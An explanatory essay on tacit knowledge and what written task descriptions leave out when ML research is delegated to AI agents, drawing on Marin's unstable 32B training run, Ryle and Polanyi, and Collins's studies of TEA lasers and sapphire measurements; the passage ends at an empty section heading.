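# Tacit knowledge and the delegation of machine learning research to AI agents

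## What is tacit knowledge, and what does a delegated ML task contain?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, whether or not anyone could. Explicit knowledge consists of words, formulas, diagrams or code that someone else can use. The distinction comes from twentieth-century philosophy, and sociologists later applied it to laboratory work. In 1970, Harry Collins began studying physicists' attempts to copy a new type of laser, and he recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that everyone who worked from the published articles alone failed. The distinction now also applies to machine learning (ML), the field that builds computer systems that learn from data, because ML researchers have begun to hand parts of their work to AI agents, mostly in writing. If a researcher leaves out something they know, the agent must already know it, find it out or work without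 it.

Take a job that comes up when laboratories train large models: training has become unstable, restore it and continue. An agent is a language model that works through a task like this in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. It starts from a task description, meaning everything that comes with the job. For the unstable run, that might be:

- Goal: return the run to steady progress and carry it to the planned end.
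- Files: the training code, the settings, the logs so far and the saved copies of the model.
- Tools: a terminal, an editor, and permission to start and stop jobs on the cluster.
- Budget: two days and a fixed allowance of chip-hours.
- Test of success: 2,000 further steps without a sudden rise in the model's error.

This description is careful, but an experienced researcher would still bring a good deal to the job that its five lines leave out. Seeing what they leave out requires a rough idea of how a training run works.

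### How a training run works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function predicts text well. In each step, the model predicts every next token (a word or piece of a word) in a batch, which is a sample of the training text. The loss measures how wrong the predictions were. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the loss for a single example as the difference between the prediction and the correct value.

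The system then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient: one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes, shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · g

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A learning rate that is too low wastes computing time. One that is too high makes the model overshoot, and the loss goes up instead of down.

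The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, √(g₁² + g₂² + …), and measures how sharply the loss on a batch changes as the parameters change. Clipping, a common safeguard, caps the norm at a value c. Whenever ‖g‖ exceeds c, the optimiser uses g · c/‖g‖ instead, which keeps the gradient's direction but shortens the step. The optimisers in most large runs also keep running averages of past gradients and use them to scale each parameter's step. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which a run can restart, has to include these averages as well as the parameters, because restarting without them can make the loss jump.

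Researchers follow all this on the loss curve, a plot of the loss over training. The loss normally drops fast and then flattens. A loss spike is a sudden rise, from which the run may or may not recover. Since nobody can afford to repeat a large run many times, teams first test their choices on proxy runs, which are small, cheap runs used to predict how the large run will go. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, warns in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that promising results at small scale sometimes do not carry over. The playbook is the company's account of training a 3-billion-parameter model.

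### What an experienced team brought to an unstable run

Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its experiments as it runs them, faced almost exactly this job with a 32-billion-parameter model. Its retrospective on the run includes the reasoning as well as the outcome. Each step used a batch of about 33 million tokens. The loss fell as expected for roughly the first 70,000 steps, but with many more spikes than the team had seen in an 8-billion-parameter model or in trials at 70 billion.

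The team asked others whether the spikes were a problem. Some said the run was doomed, some hedged, and some thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team's own experience, and that of many they consulted, suggested that a spike did no harm if the model recovered quickly and the overall path of the loss stayed the same, so they continued the run and added instrumentation. *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a condensed account of the same run on the Google Open Source Blog, describes persistent spikes appearing at around 70,000 steps. It omits the long period in which the team saw spikes and decided to tolerate them, and therefore the judgement that an agent taking over the run would most have needed.

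The repairs drew on several kinds of knowledge. The team had started with a gradient-clipping ceiling of 1.0, which is standard practice. While watching this run, they noticed that gradient norms were usually near 0.2 and that much higher values often came just before a spike, so they lowered the ceiling to 0.2. When that failed, they began to clip the optimiser's updates directly. After a tip from Luca Soldaini, a colleague in the field, they added a rule, modelled on one in the open model OLMo, to skip any step with an abnormally large update. These measures made the spikes less severe but didn't eliminate them, and by step 80,000 the run was in serious trouble.

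The team next rebuilt the optimiser's internal state from the last good checkpoint. Gradients settled for a few thousand steps, and then the spikes came back. This repair might well have passed the hypothetical success test above, 2,000 steps without a sudden rise. Marin's researchers took the relapse as a sign that the cause lay deeper in the model. When changing the optimiser also failed, they changed the model's design by adding QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that its attention layers compare, and kept the parameters from step 80,000. The loss rose once, recovered within about 10 billion tokens (some 300 steps), and the spikes disappeared. An agent told to "restore" a run could reasonably have treated the model's design as off limits.

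Calling a run "unstable" in such an instruction is already a diagnosis, and it can be wrong. Near step 190,000, in a later phase of the project, Marin's training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate evaluation text did not change. The team inferred that the data had changed during the run and that the model was fine. They traced the problem to how their software shuffled the training text.

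Experienced researchers still make mistakes. Marin's researchers considered QK-Norm at the outset but left it out, partly because the 8-billion-parameter run and the 70-billion trial had both been stable without it. They put the decision down to "some hubris". Published accounts like theirs are unusual. Hugging Face observes that published reports generally show only what worked and leave out the loss spikes and night-time debugging. It describes model training as something teams learn by doing it often.

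### Handing over the work, and stepping back in

A researcher does not have to put everything into the initial task description. Agents work over hours or days, and the researcher can read their progress and intervene by adding an instruction or correcting a mistake. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

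That figure is consistent with the idea that task descriptions leave out things agents need, but does not establish it. A person may intervene to supply missing know-how, to correct a simple mistake, or because they have changed their mind about what they want, and a count of interventions does not distinguish between these reasons.

Could a more patient researcher have written everything down in advance? Two philosophers gave reasons to doubt it, and their reasons differ.

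### Ryle's chess player and Polanyi's bicycle

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing enough facts about it. He was opposing the view that acting intelligently means first considering a true statement and then acting on it. In his counter-example, a strong chess player tells a weak one every rule, maxim and trick that comes to mind. The weak player memorises them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim at the right moment or can't see how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the first would also have to be applied, which would require another maxim, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that practice comes first and maxims are drawn from it.

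Marin's experience produces maxims of this kind. "Clip harder when gradient norms run high" is good advice for someone who can tell what counts as high in this run and when clipping is no longer the right fix.

Ryle held that it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that such statements are useful to people who are still learning. Ryle also wrote that experts "cannot tell us what they know". Both remarks are consistent with the claim that having the statement is not the same as having the skill, which is narrower than the claim that skill cannot be put into words. The example also depends on its weak player, whom Ryle stipulates to be stupid. A competent player who received the same maxims might improve a great deal, and there is no need to assume that an agent resembles the weak player.

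Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how and knowing that are two kinds of knowledge. Snowdon questions the division in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, an address that borrows Ryle's title, while according to a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ryle, much of the recent debate has misread Ryle. The outcome matters little for delegation, because even if the weak player lacks some special sort of fact, the strong player did not manage to pass it on by talking.

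Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a friend's face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) offers an explanation. When we attend to a whole, such as a face or the act of cycling, we rely on many particulars without attending to them, so we know them only through the whole they form. Turning our attention to the particulars disrupts the performance.

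Knowing the formula for a skill does not give a learner the skill. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi gives the rule for staying upright on a bicycle: when it tilts by an angle α at speed v, steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. No one has learned to ride by memorizing this rule. Another example from the article is closer to reading a loss curve. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in a lung X-ray, although the whole image is visible to them from the first day.

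"Cannot tell" is ambiguous, though. Polanyi grants that motion studies can later identify some of the movements that make up a skill, but replies that the performer knew how to make those movements before the study and could not have described them. His claim is about what one person can say at one time, and it leaves open how much an observer with good instruments might eventually write down. Later writers have disagreed about this. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi treated tacit and explicit knowledge as contents that convert into each other, while Tsoukas objected to treating tacit knowledge as content awaiting conversion.

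Polanyi also claims, more broadly, that a person must tacitly understand any explicit statement to use it, so wholly explicit knowledge is "unthinkable". If this is right, it applies to every task description, including those that agents carry out without trouble, so it cannot explain why one delegated task fails and another succeeds. Explaining that requires looking at particular pieces of knowledge.

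### Three questions about a missing piece of knowledge

Suppose an agent fails to rescue an unstable run, and a researcher reviewing its work says that anyone with experience would have known better. To conclude that the missing knowledge can't be put into words, and that delegation has reached a limit, would be to confuse three separate questions. Marin's run shows how their answers can differ.

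Anyone can check whether the knowledge is written in the task by reading the description and the files that come with it. If something is missing, the researcher may have thought it too obvious to mention, forgotten it, or never noticed relying on it. A reader therefore can't tell from the omission alone whether the knowledge could have been written down.

Some of this knowledge is easier to write down than the rest. Once somebody has checked the usual gradient norm of Marin's run, they can write it in half a line. Nobody has to explain the rule for skipping bad steps, because programmers had built it into code that others could copy. Building knowledge into a tool is one form of codification, which means turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. The judgement about which spikes are harmless is harder to write down. Marin's phrase "recovered quickly" leaves the reader to decide what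 counts as quick, and experienced people disagreed about the same curve. Collins later sorted unwritten knowledge by the reason it stays unwritten, and some of those reasons are much easier to remove than others.

*Does the agent need to be told?* An agent may have learned about QK-Norm from its training text, since several laboratories had reported that the method helps against spikes. It can read the gradient norms in the logs. It may also not need a researcher's feel for which repair to try first, if the budget allows it to try them all. Some of what it cannot find out for itself is easy to write down. For example, no log shows whether Marin's team would accept a change to the model's design halfway through, or how much computing time they would spend to save the run rather than start again, but someone could state both in one sentence.

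## What happened when laboratories tried to build lasers from written instructions?

Building the laser that Collins studied is more like delegated research than playing chess or cycling is. One laboratory had made the laser work and published articles about it, and other competent physicists tried to build their own from those articles. Collins (1974) traced how the ability to build the laser spread from Canada to Britain in *The TEA Set*.

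### Seven laboratories and one device

A gas laser passes an electric discharge through a gas, whose molecules absorb energy and release it as a beam. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from such lasers by running them at higher pressure. But above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure, a discharge usually breaks down into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. Physicists at a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", got round this by using pulses too short for an arc to build up and by running the current across the laser's axis, which kept the voltage manageable. They had built the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Origin had one running early in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in early 1970, when nobody else had got much above half an atmosphere.

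The laser was small and fairly cheap. Equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, much of it for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would own. Someone who had already built the simplest version, the "pin-bar" laser, could build another in a few days. A later type, the "double discharge" laser, ionised the gas with a preliminary discharge before the main pulse. Building one could take several weeks because the electrodes were often hard to machine.

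In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked at each one for the names of others. To find any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications and searched for papers citing the original articles, but he found no others. He interviewed members of every laboratory at length, usually with a tour of the apparatus, and later conducted interviews at five laboratories in North America. It was easy to tell who had succeeded because a working TEA laser, as Collins told Physics Today, produced an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

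When Harry Collins wrote up his study, nobody he had spoken to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those sources included preprints and internal reports, so the brevity of journal articles alone does not explain the failures.

The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Collins mapped twelve links between laboratories, and in four of them someone had spent a longer period at the other laboratory, as a visiting fellow, a student on placement or a temporary member of the source laboratory. A single visit was often not enough, and builders who went home and failed then telephoned or went back. Builders also failed to learn from go-betweens. Two of the people Collins interviewed had tried to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had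 never built the laser.

Personal ties often determined which laboratories shared information. Half the links grew out of earlier exchanges of information, and one began because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the source laboratory. The British universities hardly helped each other. Some did not know that another university was working on the same problem, but they still made no contact after Collins told them.

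### What the drawings left out

A laser that depends on very short pulses cannot tolerate much inductance, the tendency of a circuit to oppose a change in its current. A circuit diagram shows how the parts connect but not how long the wires are. Collins explained to Physics Today that a physicist working from one would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser did not work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and would have built one too. The 1974 paper has a similar story about a transformer. A scientist at Origin saw that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which physicists then thought insignificant, and he said he noticed this because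 of his previous experience.

The written instructions for the electrodes were stricter than they needed to be. The source laboratory specified the shape with equations for curves called Rogowski profiles, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the job impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both had complete success. The first British laboratory had the equations but did not know how far it could safely depart from them. Collins estimated that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

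Nobody could explain some of the failures. A British group that came late to the field, and that Collins did not include among the seven, built an exact copy of a working laser, as far as they could tell. It never worked, and they gave up. Another scientist said that laboratories did not normally demonstrate their big lasers because the machines ran unpredictably, perhaps one day in five.

The developers did not understand the laser much better. They had found the double discharge design by accident, while trying to improve the pin-bar laser. They replaced the pins with rows of fins, which did not work well, and then added trigger wires to make the electric field less uniform. The wires improved the discharge, but not for the reason the developers had in mind. One developer told Collins that he had four theories of how the device worked, which contradicted each other.

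These cases do not all support the same conclusion. One line of instructions could have given a maximum length for the lead or a tolerance for the electrodes. But nobody could have written the line that the failed copy needed, because its builders never found out what was wrong. Collins opens the paper with a broader claim that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules, which may be impossible in principle to formulate. His laser cases are compatible with that claim but do not depend on it, because most of them concern facts that somebody eventually put into words, even if only in an interview with a sociologist.

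### Silk, lard and patience

In a later case the visits themselves are better documented. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed an attempt to repeat a measurement that a group at Moscow State University under Vladimir Braginsky had been reporting for about 20 years. The quality factor, or Q, of a material describes how slowly its vibrations die away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the time in which the vibration falls to half its original size is

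t = Q · ln 2 / (π · f)

The Moscow group reported Q values up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the small crystals in these experiments, a Q of 400 million means a half-life of about 37 minutes. Physicists wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, where a high Q means less noise. Groups at several Western universities tried to repeat the result, but until 1999 none had measured a Q above about 50 million, which means a half-life of less than five minutes.

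To take the measurement, the experimenter hangs a crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration decay. Any energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the reading. In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The Glasgow group kept working with a piece of Russian sapphire that Checkhov had left behind. They tried 20 suspensions over three weeks but never got a value above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

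The Glasgow group had watched Checkhov work and trusted him, so they did not reject the result as wrong, though many scientists would have by then. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after another week of work they measured a Q above 100 million, the first such measurement in the West. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

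Collins lists what had changed in the meantime. Checkhov used much shorter threads, which made the pendulum less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He did exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time of two and a half hours and allowed more attempts. He replaced Glasgow's steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk. He repeatedly adjusted the clamp by minute amounts. The Glasgow leader said they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value when several runs gave the same result, while Checkhov would keep varying the set-up for days before he believed it.

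The thread also needed grease, though not too much. The Moscow group had written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but they did not specify how much, and the experimenters judged it by eye. One method was to grease a thicker thread with lard, hang the crystal in it to leave a thin track of grease, and then rehang the crystal with the fine thread in that track. The other was to draw the fine thread across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. Only some people had suitable skin, so the Glasgow experimenters recorded in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

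Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) describes this as a mystery that ended when Western researchers noticed the trick with the nose and ear. The evidence doesn't fully support that account. Checkhov used lard and skin grease interchangeably, and the group had also changed its threads, clamping, vacuum routine and standards of persistence. Nobody varied these one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

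Some of this knowledge was even in print. The Moscow group's book has a diagram of a crystal on a very short pendulum, but a reader could easily mistake the short thread for a drawing convention.

The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to keep trying. How long to persist with a procedure depends on how difficult it is, which scientific papers rarely report. Collins proposed that experimenters should report this difficulty by stating how many months and runs their first success took, and how many runs a new sample usually takes now.

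### Secrecy and other explanations

The obvious objection to the laser study is that the scientists who wrote the early papers did not want anyone else to succeed. Collins reports this himself. He had no doubt that the early articles did little more than claim priority, and a member of Origin told him that a published article always shows that you have done something and never enables anyone else to do it. Scientists were also guarded with visitors, though less so. No laboratory refused a visit, but some showed only parts of the apparatus, and some answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing. The second tactic worked because visitors could not ask about details they did not know were important. Scientists admitted to using it only when Collins pressed them on technical points.

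Secrecy therefore accounts for a good part of what the articles lacked, but not all of it. By Collins's account, people missed crucial features even when they examined a laser closely and nobody was hiding anything, because the source laboratory did not know which features were crucial. It could not have identified them in an article either. The sapphire case is also mixed. The Moscow group apparently practised a form of concealment by letting others believe that they might have special crystals developed for military purposes, but Checkhov can hardly have been hiding the grease when he demonstrated it.

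A paper that appeared while Collins was still at work offered a better test, because its authors had tried to tell readers everything. It included scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making the machining tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to contract the work out. Collins did not yet know how the attempt had ended. The episode suggests that even these instructions may not have been enough, but a call to check a number adds little to a written text, and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

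The study has other limits. It covered only seven laboratories, and Collins acknowledges that he chose a field that suited his argument. The field was new, so few physicists had learned its tricks as students, and it was experimental, so the tricks were visible in the apparatus. He presents the case as an illustration. The laboratories that made visits are also not directly comparable with those that didn't, because they had often failed first and had more practice by the time they succeeded. Collins later joined a laser scientist, Harrison, in building another TEA laser and shared the physical labour, which let him see the work more closely but added only one case.

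He also allowed that a laboratory might build the laser without help, by reinventing it. This was plausible, because the British defence laboratory in the study and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with the double discharge laser, although the simpler pin-bar design seems not to have occurred to them. An Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the sapphire measurement independently, using tungsten wire instead of silk. So people could get the missing knowledge by experiment without ever meeting those who had it, but the question was how much effort that would take.

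### What it costs to rediscover something

In a 1995 essay on nuclear weapons, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that explicit knowledge can be copied, but tacit knowledge has to be recreated unless someone who has it teaches it in person. They see no reason, in principle, to expect recreating it to be easier than creating it the first time. If a generation of designers died without successors, part of their ability would be lost even though their documents survived.

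Their main evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American atomic bomb. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of it from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb and was spying for them. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project had taken, and their scientific leader recalled that the information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had been at Los Alamos, the American laboratory, during the war. They wrote a manual from memory and could explain the principle and the components clearly, but they had to solve many of the practical manufacturing problems again. Their copy took five years and had a different design.

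These durations are weaker evidence than they look. Both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, a huge industrial effort, so the totals do not measure the difficulty of design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this but do not quantify it. They also accept that some of the missing knowledge may have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, and that later countries generally moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States did.

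They also concede that the second creation has one large advantage, because people who know that something is possible, and roughly which approach worked, can concentrate on that approach. The Soviet team did not have to pursue as many approaches in parallel as the Americans had. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that re-creation need be no easier than creation, and a more modest version seems safer. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that reinvention would be possible but much harder than people commonly think.

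### From apparatus to code

Secrecy matters less when a researcher hands an unstable training run to an agent than it did among the laser laboratories, because the researcher wants the job done and has no advantage to protect from the agent. Secrecy may still have reduced what the agent learned in training, since companies have commercial reasons to leave details out of their published accounts.

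The larger difference is that code can be copied exactly. MacKenzie and Spinardi use a computer program as their example of something far easier to copy than to write. An agent with the training code, the settings and a checkpoint has most of the system itself, while a physicist with a circuit diagram had only a description of a laser. The files include any unnoticed feature of the code that matters as much as the length of the lead did. The group whose exact copy never worked could only compare the two lasers by eye, but a program can compare two sets of files character by character. Copying the files does not guarantee the same result, because a run also depends on the machines, the software libraries and the order of the data. Still, the files contain much of the kind of detail that laser builders had to visit a laboratory to see.

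An exact copy of a method is most useful for repeating the same work, but research usually requires changing something. Marin's team started with the standard clipping ceiling, which was easy to copy but came with no explanation of when to change it. The builders who used banister rail had learned which features of the electrodes they could change, information that was not in the equations. A task description can fail an agent in the same way if it gives an exact value without indicating whether that value matters.

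Rediscovery may be faster with software, since a small trial can take minutes while machining an electrode took weeks, but the advantage shrinks when a fault appears only in a large run. Rediscovery also needs a reliable sign of success. Researchers could test a TEA laser by checking whether it burned the wall. In the sapphire experiments, nearly every mistake lowered the reading, so a high value was hard to get by accident. Mistakes in machine learning often raise the score instead, as when test questions have leaked into the training data. A repair to an unstable run can also look successful for a while, as one of Marin's did. It would be useful for the task description to mention Checkhov's habit of distrusting a result that had come out the same several times, and to include the record of difficulty that Collins wanted in scientific papers. An agent that knows the last such repair took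 a dozen attempts has some basis for deciding whether to continue after the third.

Agents can also ask questions, their closest equivalent to the laser builders' telephone calls, but they face the same difficulty as the visitors who got honest answers and still went home without the crucial detail. An agent can ask what the clipping ceiling should be, but it is unlikely to ask about the shuffling of the training text if nothing has led it to suspect the data. A researcher who checks the work may notice the omission, much as Checkhov would look at what the Glasgow group was doing and ask for a small change.

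## Which unwritten knowledge could be written down?

Written instructions left out both the right amount of lard on a thread and the maximum length of a capacitor's lead. Only the lead length would have been easy to add. In 2001 and again in 2010, Collins classified the reasons why know-how stays unwritten.

### Five reasons, applied to one unstable run

In the sapphire paper, Collins defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions. He lists five kinds. A hypothetical example of restoring an unstable training run can illustrate what each would mean for an agent.

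*Concealed knowledge* is what people withhold on purpose or for lack of space. Suppose a company gives the job to an agent that another firm supplies. To protect its recipe, the company describes the training text only as "mixture C", which hides that the share of program code in the mixture doubled just before the trouble began. One sentence would be enough to tell the agent this, if the company permitted it. Lack of space is a smaller problem than it was for Collins's physicists, because a task folder can hold far more than the pages a journal allows.

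*Mismatched salience* arises because a difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and two people attend to different ones. The expert does not realise that the newcomer needs a certain fact, and the newcomer does not know to ask for it. In the example, a colleague moved the run to a different group of machines at step 41,000. The researcher considers the move housekeeping, while the agent is focused on the learning rate. One sentence about the move would be enough here too, but "write more" is poor advice, because the researcher could add fifty true sentences about the run without mentioning it. Collins's remedy is for the two people to watch each other work. An agent could approximate this by sending the researcher its list of suspected causes before it changes anything, so that the researcher can notice that the change of machines is missing.

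People acquire *ostensive knowledge* when someone points, demonstrates or lets them feel a thing, and words, diagrams and photographs do not convey it. One of the Glasgow experimenters could tell from the band of grease on a crystal that there was not quite enough, and called this a feel. The equivalent for the training run is recognizing by sight a spike that will pass. A longer definition of "recovered quickly" would help a little. A file of past spikes, each labeled harmless or dangerous, would probably help more because it points to examples, though a label alone does not show which feature of the curve was the reason for it.

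*Unrecognized knowledge* is a habit that matters without the expert knowing it. A visitor picks it up without either of them noticing. Suppose the researcher always restarts from the second-to-last checkpoint because an old cluster used to corrupt the newest file. The habit also discards the stretch in which bad gradients had begun to distort the optimiser's running averages. If asked for everything relevant, the researcher would leave the habit out. Writing it down helps only after someone discovers that it matters, which they could do by finding the habit in the commands from earlier rescues and trying a restart from each checkpoint.

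*Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge* covers things people do without knowing how they do them, such as producing acceptable phrases in their native language. The double name reflects a dispute over whether science will ever explain such abilities. In the example, it is the ability to interpret "restore the run" as this laboratory would mean it, in situations nobody foresaw. Collins holds that people acquire such abilities only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, so a longer description would not give them to a reader who lacked them. But a reader often has them already. Collins found that the Moscow and Glasgow groups did not need to pass on any of this knowledge, because they shared the same broad language of science. His finding does not show whether a language model shares that language too.

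The five kinds can overlap. Collins classifies the greasing of the thread as mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge. It makes more sense to treat the kinds as obstacles to writing knowledge down than as separate categories, since several may apply to one piece of know-how.

Collins describes four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine, not all of which require writing it down. Contact makes things obvious that were not obvious before. Better science lets people state what they had not known they knew. A skill may spread through a whole community while remaining tacit. Someone may also package the procedure in a "turnkey" device so that users no longer need the skill, as programmers did with the rule for skipping abnormal updates.

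### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

The 2001 definition covers knowledge that people haven't written down and knowledge that they can't write down. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, finds this confusion throughout the subject, since the dictionary's "tacit" means unexpressed, while Polanyi's slogan is about what we cannot tell. The book therefore divides tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit.

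Nothing fundamental prevents people from writing down relational tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins gives secrets and mismatched saliences as examples, and says that much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind. Habits that nobody has recognised also seem to belong here, since people can describe them once they notice them. More writing helps with relational knowledge, "at least a bit at a time".

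Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body and brain. Collins believes that science can in principle describe it, but the description may be useless to a learner. People cannot use Polanyi's formula to ride a bicycle because they cannot calculate fast enough, but a robot with quicker reactions might. Skilled typists slow down when they consciously follow the rules they first learned, while a typing machine does not. Written rules can therefore help a machine even when they would not help a person. A researcher's trained ability to judge a curve by eye may be partly somatic. If so, a program that measures the curve could replace some of that ability.

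Collective tacit knowledge depends on living in a society and knowing what its members would accept. In Collins's example of a master baker, engineers can mechanise much of the work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. A laboratory makes a similar judgement when it decides how much damage a rescued run may have and still count as saved. A researcher can write a rule for one case, such as accepting a final loss up to 0.02 above the forecast, but the next case may involve a different problem, such as a model that has become worse at arithmetic while its loss looks fine. Collins says that we cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allows that a future scientific explanation of social life might change this.

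He also insists that the three kinds usually occur together in a single activity. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, takes a compatible view of social science. Zhang sorts research activities by how far people can codify them and how much tacit knowledge they need, and argues that every stage of a project includes some work an agent can take over and some it cannot. Zhang offers this as a conceptual framework, not an empirical test.

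Critics have objected to the classification on several grounds. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, argues that the relational kind doesn't belong in it. If one person knows a fact and doesn't mention it, the fact is explicit for that person and unknown to the other, so it is tacit for neither. This objection holds for the move to new machines, which the researcher could report at once if asked, but not for the checkpoint habit, which the researcher has never put into words. The agent is equally hindered in both cases. Collins notes that all three kinds feel the same to the person who lacks them, so a failed handover does not by itself show which kind was missing.

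Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, criticises Collins for shifting from analysing knowledge to analysing tasks. If a robot can balance a bicycle using a formula, Collins counts human cycling as less tacit, although nothing about human cyclists has changed. This approach looks odd as a theory of knowledge, but it is useful for delegation, because a researcher who hands over a task needs to know whether something else could do it from a text or a program, whatever form the skill takes in the researcher's own mind.

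Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, rejects the idea of collective tacit knowledge, arguing that Collins's evidence shows people interacting but not a group possessing knowledge. Even if Turner is right, a newcomer would still have to learn from other people what they will accept.

### What it costs to write things down

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) describe themselves as sceptical of how their colleagues use the word "tacit". Their argument, which Kimble sets out in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, relies on the idea of a codebook, an authorised dictionary that people use to interpret messages and documents.

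Cowan and fellow economists distinguish knowledge that people have articulated, knowledge that they could articulate but have not, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. They set the last aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on the second, which they divide by whether a codebook exists. Sometimes one exists, but the members of a group know it so well that they never consult it, and an outsider watching them concludes that they work by tacit skill. The economists think that many studies of tacit knowledge have made this mistake. In other cases no codebook exists, perhaps because nobody has disputed what to do and the group has never needed one. If a dispute arises, an authority may settle it and write the rules. If there is no authority, people may follow a guru.

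Whether anyone writes a codebook depends, on this view, on the costs and benefits that people expect. If a note costs F hours to write and M hours to keep up to date, and saves s hours on each of n occasions, it is worth writing when

n · s > F + M

A note on handling loss spikes might take six hours to write and save twenty minutes each time a training run needs rescuing. It would recover the time spent writing it after 18 rescues. A team with five rescues a year would need more than three and a half years to reach that point, and might reasonably keep relying on the one colleague who knows what to do. If agents attempt fifty rescues a year, the team would reach it in under five months, which gives it a stronger incentive to write down the same knowledge.

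The software Zhang describes shows people responding to such an incentive. It is a set of 26 "skills" that equip an agent for social science research, and it includes stylistic notes on 127 published papers, the conventions of 22 journals, and 53 points at which the agent must check quality. Many researchers learn conventions like these by reading and by having papers rejected. Someone found it worthwhile to write them down once an agent could use them. Zhang still thinks agents struggle with the tacit knowledge of a field.

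Maintaining a note can take more time than the note saves. If the laboratory changes its optimiser every year and each change requires two hours of revision, a note used in five rescues a year saves 100 minutes but takes 120 to maintain. Kimble points out that codification takes a lot of work when people have to invent the concepts first, when they disagree, and when the activity keeps changing. All three conditions hold for loss spikes. Old written rules can also mislead, as the standard clipping ceiling did in Marin's run. Kimble also recounts that Xerox's early efforts at codification recorded how the company thought people should work and ignored what they had learned in practice, which later proved vital.

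The economists' argument explains a good deal of what task descriptions lack, but it can't show how much tacit knowledge could be written down with enough effort, because it excludes what nobody can articulate. The idea of a forgotten codebook does not fit the laser study well either. Origin's physicists had not internalised a manual that mentioned the length of the lead, because they did not yet know that the length mattered. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, also object that Cowan and colleagues blur knowledge about the world with skill. They add that people can rarely codify a body of knowledge without losing something.

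### No rule contains the rules for its own use

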